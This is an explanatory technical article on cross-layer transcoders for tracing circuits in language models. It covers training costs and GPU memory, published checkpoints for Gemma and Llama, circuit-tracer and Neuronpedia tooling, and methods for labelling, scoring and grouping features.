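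The rounding introduces a reported reconstruction error of 12.5%. If this is the length of the error relative to the length of the vector, the error is only 1.6% of the squared length, which is small next to the 25% of variance that the CLT leaves unexplained. If it is already a share of the squared length, it is half as large as the CLT's own error, and the compression could limit how good the CLT can get.

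In either case, reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the features survive compression. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with original and compressed activations and counted how many of the original features reappeared. Simple 4-bit rounding with one scale per token preserved 15.6% of them, fewer than the 23.0% preserved by retraining on the original data with a different random seed. A few coordinates with very large values caused this loss by using up most of the available levels. Rescaling each coordinate separately before rounding raised the share to 38.0% at the same file size. SAEs trained on this rescaled 4-bit format and on 16-bit activations had almost identical reconstruction errors, even though the 16-bit format preserved 60.6% of features.

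Yeung tested only SAEs on the residual stream, so the percentages won't apply to CLTs. CLT-Forge's 8-bit rounding is much finer, but it also uses one scale for many coordinates, so rescaling each coordinate first would be an easy precaution.

### Fitting a CLT onto GPUs

The CLT that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features per layer and about 20 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 41 GB. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, also stores two running averages for each one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that training became unstable unless these averages were kept at 32 bits, which adds 163 GB. The total is 204 GB before counting gradients and activations, far more than the 80 GB on each H100 processor that Draye and colleagues used.

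Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had some success dropping one of the two averages, and in some cases could store both at 8 bits. Even with both at 8 bits, about 82 GB remains, which is too much memory to train this CLT in the ordinary way on one H100.

The usual solution is feature sharding, in which each GPU holds the encoders and decoders for a subset of the features. Every GPU receives the same batch and computes its own features' contribution to each prediction, and the GPUs then exchange and sum these contributions. With eight GPUs, each one holds about 26 GB of weights and running averages. The more common way to train on several GPUs, in which each has a full copy of the transcoder and works on different data, would need 204 GB on each.

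Sharding a CLT across GPUs requires them to communicate. Ameisen and colleagues report that, in their setup, a CLT needs the same arithmetic per GPU as PLTs, but its network traffic is greater by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. The extra traffic matters most when the CLT doesn't fit on a single machine, which usually holds eight GPUs, because connections between machines are slower.

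Sparse decoding reduces the arithmetic by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features. In CLT-Forge, with a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, it was faster than ordinary matrix multiplication once fewer than about 100 features were active. The Llama run reached that point a third of the way through training. Speed also depends on the software routine used, and in a test by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the slowest took 8.35 seconds for a calculation that the fastest did in 0.84.

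Sparsity can also reduce the traffic between GPUs. If the GPUs divide the decoders by output coordinate instead of by feature, they exchange only the few active features and not the full predictions. Ameisen and colleagues described this in 2025 but did not implement it. Zhuo and colleagues have since combined it with sparse decoding on 128 GPUs, which cut the time per step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Their method suits this well because it keeps the number of active features per token fixed. With JumpReLU the number varies, and sparse decoding would ignore the gradients that inactive features near their thresholds receive.

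### What a training run costs

Draye and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 1B CLT on 307 million tokens of web text. The run took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 GPU-hours. The CLT explained 74.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with a mean L0 of 22.5. The paper does not specify whether this L0 is per layer or over all layers; if it is per layer, about 360 features are active per token in total.

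EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October price of $2.74 an hour based on actual rentals, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The run would cost $385 at the first price and $497 at the second. It would cost $730 at the $5.19 that AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists for H100s in one US zone. One-year contract prices rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

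| CLT | Features, all layers | Training tokens | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained by Draye and colleagues | 0.3 million | 209 million | 41 | $111 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained by Draye and colleagues | 1.0 million | 307 million | 141 | $385 |
| Gemma 2 2B, estimate by Ameisen and colleagues | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | $575 |
| Gemma 2 9B, estimate by Ameisen and colleagues | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | $10,500 |

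The two Gemma estimates are probably too low for anyone using public tools. They assume that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradients. Ameisen and colleagues also assume that the GPUs reach half of their maximum speed. The same method gives about 21 GPU-hours for the Llama run, which actually took nearly seven times as long. The difference presumably comes from loading data, communication and less optimised code. If a Gemma 2 2B run exceeded its estimate by the same factor, it would need about 1,400 GPU-hours and cost about $3,800.

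These figures cover one successful run and exclude storage and the trial runs needed to find a good $\lambda$. The trial runs can easily cost more than the final run. Five attempts at the Llama CLT would cost about $1,900. Cross-Layer TopK removes the search for $\lambda$, and downloading a published CLT avoids the cost of training.

Larger runs take much more compute. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens to train the largest CLT on their 18-layer model and about 16 billion for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the speed Zhuo and colleagues measured, training on their 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours with the faster decoding and 14,200 without it.

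Spending more to train a larger CLT improves its accuracy slowly. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, for example from 27% to 24%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested (8,192 to 32,768 features per layer), halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9% without adding any weights, but researchers then have twice as many features to interpret on every token.

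## Published checkpoints and what they make possible

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski have published checkpoints (trained weights that others can load) of their CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced them on 6 August 2025, along with version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, which added support for CLTs. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as fellows at Anthropic, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey.

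### Three CLTs for two models

The checkpoints are on Hugging Face under the account mntss. Each checkpoint's name includes its total number of features, and dividing that by the number of layers gives the number of features per layer.

| Checkpoint | Features per layer | Total features | Activation | All weights | Encoders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clt-gemma-2-2b-426k | 16,384 | 425,984 | ReLU | 28 GB | 2.0 GB |
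| clt-gemma-2-2b-2.5M | 98,304 | 2,555,904 | ReLU | 171 GB | 11.8 GB |
| clt-llama-3.2-1b-524k | 32,768 | 524,288 | ReLU | 20 GB | 2.1 GB |

The sizes in the last two columns are calculated from the weight counts at 16 bits per weight, so the files would be twice as large at 32 bits.

The larger Gemma CLT takes up six times as much disk space as the smaller one. If the trend Zhuo and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B also holds for Gemma, six times as many features would reduce the unexplained variance by about a quarter. A larger CLT can also represent narrower concepts that a smaller one merges or misses. For a first look at a prompt, the smaller CLT is probably enough.

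Hanna and colleagues list the model, the type of transcoder and the activation function for each set of these CLTs, but not the training text, the L0 or the share of variance explained. Neuronpedia's *8-CLT-HP*, the page for layer 8 of the larger Gemma CLT, shows "No Configuration Found" where such details would go. A user can measure the number of active features and the reconstruction error in each layer by running the model and the CLT on a few thousand tokens. For comparison, the CLTs of Draye and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues left 25% to 27% of the variance unexplained. This check is most useful on the kind of text the researcher plans to study, since a CLT that does well on web pages may do badly on code.

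### What the download saves

The download also saves researchers the work of collecting example texts. They learn what a feature responds to by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. To find these passages, they have to run the model and the CLT over a large body of text and keep a record for every feature. Anyone who uses their own CLT with circuit-tracer has to do this. According to Hanna and colleagues, they also have to upload the weights with a configuration file that specifies where in the model the CLT reads and writes, and may have to write a function to load the weights.

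The feature records for the Gemma 2 2B PLTs in mntss's *gemma-scope-transcoders* take up roughly 130 to 165 MB per layer, or about 10 kilobytes per feature. At that rate, the records for the 2.5 million features of the larger Gemma CLT would take up over 20 GB.

Neuronpedia has collected examples for the larger Gemma CLT. For one layer 0 feature, *GEMMA-2-2B · 0-CLT-HP · 90995*, the examples come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, taken from the Pile, a public text collection, without its copyrighted parts. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in a million would have only about two examples. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the feature's short description, "technical terms", and nobody has scored how well it predicts when the feature is active.

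The user still has to load the model and transcoder and run attribution, but this takes about five lines of Python. The user gives circuit-tracer the names of the model and the transcoder repository, then passes it a prompt, and the library returns a graph showing which features influenced which.

Interpretation takes much longer. The user has to read examples for the important features, group the features that play the same role, and test the resulting explanation by changing the features' activations. Hanna and colleagues describe the labelling and grouping as highly manual. In *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the software company BluelightAI used its own CLTs to trace how a Qwen model names the person who was US president in 2010, and found that even small insights of this kind took significant manual effort.

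### Running a dictionary larger than its model

circuit-tracer keeps a CLT's decoders on disk and loads only the vectors it needs, so a single GPU can run the larger Gemma CLT alongside its model. The whole encoder has to be available, because finding the active features requires comparing the residual stream with every encoder vector.

Loading decoders selectively depends on the SafeTensors file format, which lets a program read part of a file without loading the rest. If a prompt activates 10,000 features in the larger Gemma CLT, spread evenly over the layers, each feature has decoder vectors for 13.5 layers on average. Each vector is 2,304 numbers long, so a feature takes up about 62 kilobytes, and the whole prompt needs about 0.6 GB of decoder weights out of 159 GB.

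Hanna and colleagues state that memory use with the two smaller CLTs stays fairly close to that of the model alone. At 16 bits, Gemma 2 2B takes up about 5.2 GB, and the encoders of the 426k CLT bring the total to 7.2 GB. With the 2.5M CLT's encoders instead, the total is 17 GB, more than three times the model's size. The library can also keep encoders on disk, which would reduce memory use but require more disk reads for every prompt.

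Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 40 GB for larger models. They report that Gemma 2 2B works on the free version of Google Colab. Colab's free machines have 12.7 GB of RAM and a T4 GPU with 15 GB of memory.

The figures are not split between PLTs and CLTs. The library's basic example loads Google's Gemma Scope PLTs, so the figures most safely apply to those. They should also apply to the 426k CLT, because its encoders are the same size as those of PLTs with 16,384 features per layer. The two differ mainly in disk space, with the CLT taking about 28 GB and the PLTs about 4 GB. The 2.5M CLT does not fit on a T4 with its encoders loaded, so a user would need a GPU with 24 GB or the option that keeps the encoders on disk.

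By the same arithmetic, the Llama model and its CLT need only about 4.6 GB for their weights, but in their guide to the library, Hanna and colleagues mark the Llama demonstration notebook as needing a local GPU rather than Colab. The restriction may come from Llama's PLTs, which are a separate download, or from the attribution step.

Attribution needs memory beyond what the weights take up, and longer prompts need more. The number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the number of possible links between features. By default, the library limits attribution to 7,500 feature nodes. A user who runs out of memory can lower that limit, process fewer features at a time, or move parts of the model off the GPU. The November 2025 version could use only one GPU and did not support Apple's graphics processors.

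### Tracing circuits in a browser

Neuronpedia offers the same method without installation. The research organisation Decode runs the site and built its graph tool on circuit-tracer. Johnny Lin leads the project. A user picks a model and a set of transcoders, types a prompt, and gets an interactive graph. Clicking a feature shows its examples and a machine-written description, which the local version of the library does not provide. The user can pin and group features and save or share the result. Since August 2025, users have also been able to change a feature's activation from the graph page and see how the output changes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that users had made more than 7,000 graphs by then.

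The browser tool is a good way to learn the method, but its graphs for Gemma 2 2B normally come from Gemma Scope's PLTs, which have 16k features per layer, rather than from the CLTs. For example, Hanna and colleagues describe using the 2.5M CLT to study how Gemma completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, but the Neuronpedia graph they link to is listed under the Gemma Scope PLTs. Every feature number in the link is below 16,384, as one would expect from a PLT with that many features. Anyone comparing CLT and PLT circuits should check which set produced each graph.

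The tool also covers only some models. Hanna and colleagues (2025) list Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, for which the tool at first accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues added Gemma 3 in January 2026 (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Llama 3.2 1B is in neither list, so its CLT is mainly useful to people who can run Python on their own GPU.

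### CLTs for other models

Several other groups have published CLTs, all but one for fairly small models. The exception is a CLT for gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, also from the mntss account. Hanna and colleagues' guide lists it with the others.

BluelightAI has published one CLT each for the base versions of Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B, and last updated the 1.7B CLT in March 2026. Both have "20k" in their names, which probably refers to the number of features per layer. Hansen, who trained them, reports that they work with circuit-tracer. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* says that clear, abstract features were easier to find in them than in other published dictionaries, but describes this as an anecdotal impression, so it is weak evidence that the CLTs are better.

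For GPT-2, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI has uploaded a ReLU CLT, *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*, without describing how it was made. ctigges's *gpt2-clts* is more useful for comparing designs because it has at least five variants, which differ in whether they share decoders and how they choose active features. Researchers can use them to test whether a circuit depends on these choices. Training a new CLT for GPT-2 also takes little compute because the model is small.

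The best-documented release is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It includes SAEs and PLTs for all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, but CLTs only for the two smallest, 270M and 1B. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the CLTs with widths of 256k and 512k and target L0 values of 50 and 150. These widths are almost certainly totals across all layers. With 512k features per layer, the CLT for the 1B model would have about 228 billion weights, whereas a total of 512k, or roughly 20,000 features in each of the 26 layers, gives about 9 billion.

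There are separate versions for the base models and the instruction-tuned ones, which Google trained further to answer users. Each version comes with and without a skip connection, a learned linear map from an MLP layer's input straight to its output. The skip connection models the linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the features to model the rest.

McDougall and colleagues reduced training time by starting each CLT from PLTs they had already trained. Working upwards from the first layer, they kept a portion of each PLT's features. For each feature they kept, they discarded the features in later layers whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. This removes many of the near-copies that make PLT circuits long, such as the chain of Copenhagen features. They then trained the combined dictionary, starting with a high target L0 and lowering it over 50,000 steps.

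This method might leave the CLT's features close to the PLT features they started from. McDougall and colleagues tracked this for a related model, a crosscoder initialized from several SAEs, and found that its decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their initial values. They concluded that the initial features were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed to learn. Training may also have settled near its starting point, and would have found different features if it had started from random weights. If so, these CLTs would be weaker evidence that CLTs and PLTs find the same concepts.

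Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the PLTs with skip connections over the CLTs for attribution graphs. This is surprising because McDougall and colleagues found that, on a test prompt, the CLT's graph needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence on the output. The reason may be practical, since PLTs are available for every size of Gemma 3 and take less compute to run. They are also easier to load, because circuit-tracer lists only PLTs as supported for Gemma 3, though these need an experimental part of the library that is slower and uses more memory.

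Public work on CLTs seems to have slowed in 2026. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that combine transcoders with sparse features for attention, which OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, had trained. They also announced support for a set of TopK transcoders from researchers at Meta, but these are PLTs. Judging by their titles, the posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, from May to October 2026 were mainly about other methods. The checkpoints from August 2025 are still the obvious starting point for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

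### The limits of a fixed dictionary

A checkpoint contains a fixed set of features. If a concept has no feature of its own, its effect in a circuit is spread over other features or included in an error node, which represents the part of an MLP output that the CLT failed to reconstruct. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases error nodes were so prevalent that they could not trace the important circuits. A researcher who has this problem with Gemma 2 2B can switch to the larger CLT, but Hanna and Piotrowski published only one size for Llama 3.2 1B.

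In principle, a user could repair a checkpoint by training it further on the text it handles badly. But this needs nearly as much memory as training from scratch, so a researcher with a single GPU has to use the dictionary as it is. With the 16-bit weights and 32-bit running averages described above, the memory needed is about 102 GB for the Llama CLT, 142 GB for the smaller Gemma CLT and 854 GB for the larger one.

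The checkpoints for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B are for the base models, which only continue text. Many questions, such as why a model refuses a request, are about instruction-tuned versions, whose weights are different. One of the library's demo notebooks applies transcoders for the base model to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. This has some support from earlier work at Google DeepMind, which found that SAEs for a base model need little change to work on its instruction-tuned version. McDougall and colleagues still trained their dictionaries further on chat data for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, using prompts from two public collections of conversations and the models' own replies. Users of dictionaries without this further training should compare the reconstruction error on the base and instruction-tuned models before trusting a circuit.

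The training text also determines which concepts get features, because training uses a CLT's limited number of features for whatever most reduces error on that text. A topic that was rare there may have few features or none, even if the language model has learned a lot about it. McDougall and colleagues trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data, which makes such gaps less likely. For the Hanna and Piotrowski checkpoints, high error on a topic could mean that the training text had little of it or that the model's computation there is hard to express with sparse features, and the checkpoint alone is not enough to tell which.

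A single checkpoint is one of many dictionaries that training could have produced. Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs trained with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0, so a researcher can check whether a feature or circuit on Gemma 3 appears in more than one of them. Gemma 2 2B has CLTs in two sizes, which allow a rougher version of this check. For Llama 3.2 1B, the closest substitute that circuit-tracer supports is the separately trained PLTs, but these could also disagree with the CLT because their designs differ.

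## Reading what a single feature means

A downloaded CLT contains only weights, so nothing in the files links feature 1861 of layer 0 to the word "Texas". A researcher has to work out such meanings by looking at when a feature is active and what effect it has.

### Example texts and links

Most readings of a feature start with passages in which it is active, highlighted to show how strongly it activates on each token. Ameisen and colleagues took their passages from public collections of documents and chat conversations. For each feature, they show the passages that activate it most strongly and others with activations spread between that maximum and zero.

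The weaker examples matter because they are often more mixed. In the 18-layer model, one feature that is active on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Its strongest examples would therefore suggest a feature for "synergy", even though its activation on the prompt would suggest one for Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues kept it in their group of Jordan features because only its role on that prompt mattered for the grouping.

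A feature's links to other features help explain its meaning when its example texts are unclear. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Some features receive input from the features for "Digital" and "Analytics" and raise the score of "DAG". These links support the label "say DA_", which would be hard to guess from the example texts alone.

### Adding up a feature's decoders

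A researcher also looks at which output tokens a feature promotes or suppresses. A PLT feature has one decoder vector, so its direct effect on a token's score is the dot product of that vector and the vector the model uses to score the token, multiplied by the activation. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, so Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a study of GPT-2 small by an interpretability company, adds them up first:

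$$v_f^{\ell} = \sum_{i=\ell}^{L} a_f^{\ell}\, W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to i}, \qquad \text{effect on token } t = v_f^{\ell} \cdot W^U_t.$$

Here $a_f^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $f$ in layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to i}$ is its decoder vector for layer $i$, and $W^U_t$ is the scoring vector of token $t$. Feature $s$ in the three-layer example above adds a total of $(1.5, 2)$ to the stream. Ignoring normalisation, if the scoring vector of "Copenhagen" were $(1, 0.5)$, $s$ would raise its score by $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$. It would lower the score of a token with the scoring vector $(-1, 0.25)$ by 1.

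This sum counts only the feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out what later layers do with what the feature writes, so Ameisen and colleagues find lists of promoted tokens more meaningful for features in later layers. The sum can also hide a feature's role. If a feature adds a direction at layer 5 and removes it at layer 20, its total is near zero, even though features in between may depend on that direction.

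A feature's output effects and its example texts sometimes suggest different meanings. One layer 8 feature in Goodfire's CLT is most active just before larger years in a sequence of dates. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it promotes large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the starting year ends in 90. Goodfire suggests that the output effect may be misleading because it isolates one feature, whereas in the example texts the feature acts alongside all the others.

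### From input features to output features

Ameisen and colleagues describe a rough progression through the layers. Input features, common in early layers, activate on particular tokens or closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote a particular next token and are labeled "say X". The features in between are more abstract and take more work to label.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured how strongly features from the larger Gemma 2 2B CLT activate on short, related prompts, and their examples fit this progression. A layer 0 feature activates at 8.8 on "iPhone" and only 0.6 on "Apple". A layer 4 feature is active on "Hopper" (21.4) and "painting" (13.5), and also on "paintings" (10.1) in a sentence that names no artist. A layer 11 feature reaches 22.4 on the last word of "The company that makes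 Oracle Database was founded by", where a founder's name should come next. The model has 26 layers, so output features can appear well before the final ones.

### Three features of the Gemma CLT

Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of this CLT, with automatic labels, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the ten tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The site numbers layers from 0, so Gemma's last layer is 25.

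On Neuronpedia, two different language models labelled feature 1861 of layer 0 "Texas". The feature is active on 0.173% of tokens, or about one in 580. Its output list is a poor guide to its meaning, because the feature suppresses several spellings of "Texas" and most strongly promotes old-fashioned spellings such as "myſelf" and "Houſe". The suppression probably occurs because Gemma uses the same vector to represent a token at the start and to score it at the end. At "Texas", the residual stream therefore initially favours "Texas" as the next word, and early layers have to cancel that.

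Feature 74186 of layer 22 is harder to read, and Neuronpedia lists two conflicting labels for it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "general news snippets", while OpenAI's o3, using an older labelling method, produced "references to Texas and Texas-related proper nouns or institutions". The output list supports o3's label, since the feature lowers the scores of "Texas" (−1.41) and "Dallas" (−1.11), and the tokens it promotes are unrelated and gain at most 0.59. The feature may activate on mentions of Texas and make the model less likely to repeat the name immediately.

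The third example is feature 74108 of layer 20, which Birardi and Paulo label "say capital". On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it is active only on "is", with an activation of 3.6, so it could be mistaken for a feature that detects the word "is". On a longer sentence that defines a capital city, it reaches about 63 on the "the" just before "capital". It also reaches 26.3 on the "is" before "Austin" and 20.9 on the "the" before "seat of government". The label is probably a little too narrow, since the feature seems to anticipate a capital's name or description as well as the word "capital".

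Some feature pages have nothing to interpret. Neuronpedia lists another layer 20 feature with no label, no known activations and a density of 0.000%. The feature may be dead, or the sampled text may not include anything that activates it.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read 2.5 million features by hand, so Neuronpedia has language models write most labels. Its older method gives the model example tokens with their activations. This works for input features but often fails for output features, whose meaning depends on the next token.

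Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a replacement method that gives the model three lists: the most strongly activating tokens, the tokens right after them, and the tokens the feature most promotes. Lin's examples are PLT features for Gemma 2 2B. The older method described one of them as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the new method labelled it "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because an 8 always followed the activating token.

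The new method leaves out suppressed tokens, which may explain the poor label on the layer 22 Texas feature. Neuronpedia has a similar case in layer 20, where a feature labelled "the" mainly suppresses "low", "least" and "lowest". Lin also expects the method to miss subtle patterns over longer passages, because the model often works from lists of tokens instead of full text. Other labels, such as "Technical and diverse topics" for Neuronpedia's feature 74218 in layer 22, are too vague to use. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

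### Scoring the labels

A second language model, the judge, can test a label by using it to predict when the feature is active. Paulo et al. describe a widely used version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In the variant called detection, the judge sees a label and a set of texts and must pick out those that activate the feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses five activating and five random texts, so random guessing gets about half of them right. In another variant, fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

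*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that labels scored significantly better when the model writing them saw examples from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. EleutherAI also draws the activating test texts from across that range, so that a label cannot score well just by describing the strongest activations.

Random texts make it too easy for an overly broad label to pass the test. Suppose a feature is active only on names of Texan universities but its label is "Texas". All five activating texts mention Texas and the random ones almost certainly don't, so the judge gets a perfect score. Birardi and Paulo point to a more basic problem. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that automatic scores for SAEs can be similar whether the underlying transformer has been trained or still has random weights. A high score shows that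 a label predicts a feature's activity, but the feature may still play no useful part in the model's computation.

Comparing labels from several models is an easy extra check. *DECODE* (2026) does this for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, using labels that three language models wrote independently. The same check would have flagged the layer 22 Texas feature.

### Dictionary size and the open CLTs

Ameisen and colleagues scored CLTs of different sizes with two tests that use a language model as judge. On both tests, features from larger CLTs were more interpretable, although these CLTs also trained for longer. CLTs scored better than PLTs, and both scored much better than thresholded neurons, which are the model's own neurons with all activations below a cut-off set to zero.

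The result for neurons is open to dispute. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that automatic evaluations rate neurons about as highly as SAE and transcoder features. The two results are easier to reconcile if we consider accuracy as well as interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues could make neurons about as interpretable as their smallest dictionaries by raising the activation cut-off, but this discards weaker activity that the model also uses.

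There appear to be no published interpretability scores for the CLTs that Hanna and Piotrowski released for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The nearest evidence comes from PLTs on the same models. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes features from their weights alone and validates the descriptions. This worked for 32.7% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 58.8% in GPT-2 small. The remaining features may still be meaningful, since many depend on context that this method cannot capture. In Gemma's layer 12, for example, most features respond to very specific patterns in context. Users of the open CLTs should therefore do their own scoring of the features they rely on, ideally on texts similar to their prompts.

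### Where readings go wrong

A concept that seems simple to a person is often split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. This complicates the finding that larger CLTs are more interpretable, because narrow features may be easier to label, but a researcher needs more of them to cover one concept. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities that isn't active on New York or Los Angeles.

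It can be unclear whether such splitting comes from the model or the transcoder. For example, to find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into pieces.

Example texts can also suggest the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues could check their arithmetic labels by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the example texts, but it was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7 + 8. They made several such mistakes on a task where they could check every case, and they expect labels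 for less clear-cut concepts, such as the many shades of refusal, to be much worse.

The "6 + 9" feature is an example of what they call lookup-table features, each of which covers one combination of inputs. Part of the reason for these features is mathematical. Before the threshold, a feature's activation is a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. If $f(x, y)$ is this value for the numbers $x$ and $y$, then

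$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If each number contributes separately to a feature's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A "sum is 5" feature would need its input to be above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but then it would also be above the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, where the feature should be inactive. The model's neurons have the same constraint, so some intermediate step is necessary.

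Lookup tables may still be a poor description of how the model represents numbers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and co-authors that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Transcoder graphs of addition don't recover the helix. The training loss doesn't reward a CLT for preserving the arrangement of numbers, so it can split a smooth curve into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are compatible and see the features as coarse and fine versions of the same calculation.

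Other features are active on nearly every token of a prompt. In Birardi and Paulo's examples, feature 66851 of layer 7 in the Gemma CLT is active on all seven words of "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", with activations from 15.6 on "of" to 51.1 on "capital". Their software named it "(capital) related", but their prompts for this feature were all about states and capitals, so it could respond to that subject or be active on most text. Running it on unrelated passages would help to tell which.

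### Grouping features by hand

Researchers work around feature splitting with supernodes, groups of features treated as one. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. On this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features influence the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features according to the claim they wanted to test, sometimes by similar example texts and sometimes by similar links or output effects. Ideally, the features in a group promote one another and push later features in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their links, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed. Manual grouping probably loses information and makes prompts hard to compare, because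 a different subset of similar features may be active on each one. It also takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to Birardi and Paulo.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping for Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original but vary its content, and the software measures each feature's activation on every probe. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes counts as a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" counts as a "say X" feature. Two other roles cover features that respond to a family of related words and features that are active throughout a prompt. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The process takes 14 to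 24 minutes per prompt on one GPU.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. Completeness is the share of direct input to the graph's nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, that comes from grouped features. A manually grouped graph scored 0.30 and 0.70, respectively. The automatic graph had 458 grouped features, compared with 21 in the manual one, so its higher scores are weak evidence of better groups.

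Swapping answers is a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the hand-made Texas groups, a difference too small to favour either. Random features never produced the swap, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, produced it for at most 6 states. The hand-made groups used far fewer features, which suggests that most of the 458 features add little to this test.

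They then repeated the test on all pairs of states and on three other kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
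| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These rates come from the best of several attempts for each pair, with varying combinations of groups and strengths. When Birardi and Paulo changed all three groups (city, state and capital) at one fixed strength, only 31.5% of the state swaps worked. They also searched over strengths for the random and most-influential features, so the large gap between the methods is still evidence that the groups capture something real.

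A successful swap shows that a group has roughly the right effect, but individual labels within it can still be wrong. The rules name a feature after the word with the highest activation, so they labeled the layer 4 feature "Hopper" even though it is active on paintings in general. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent groups on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French words to the list.

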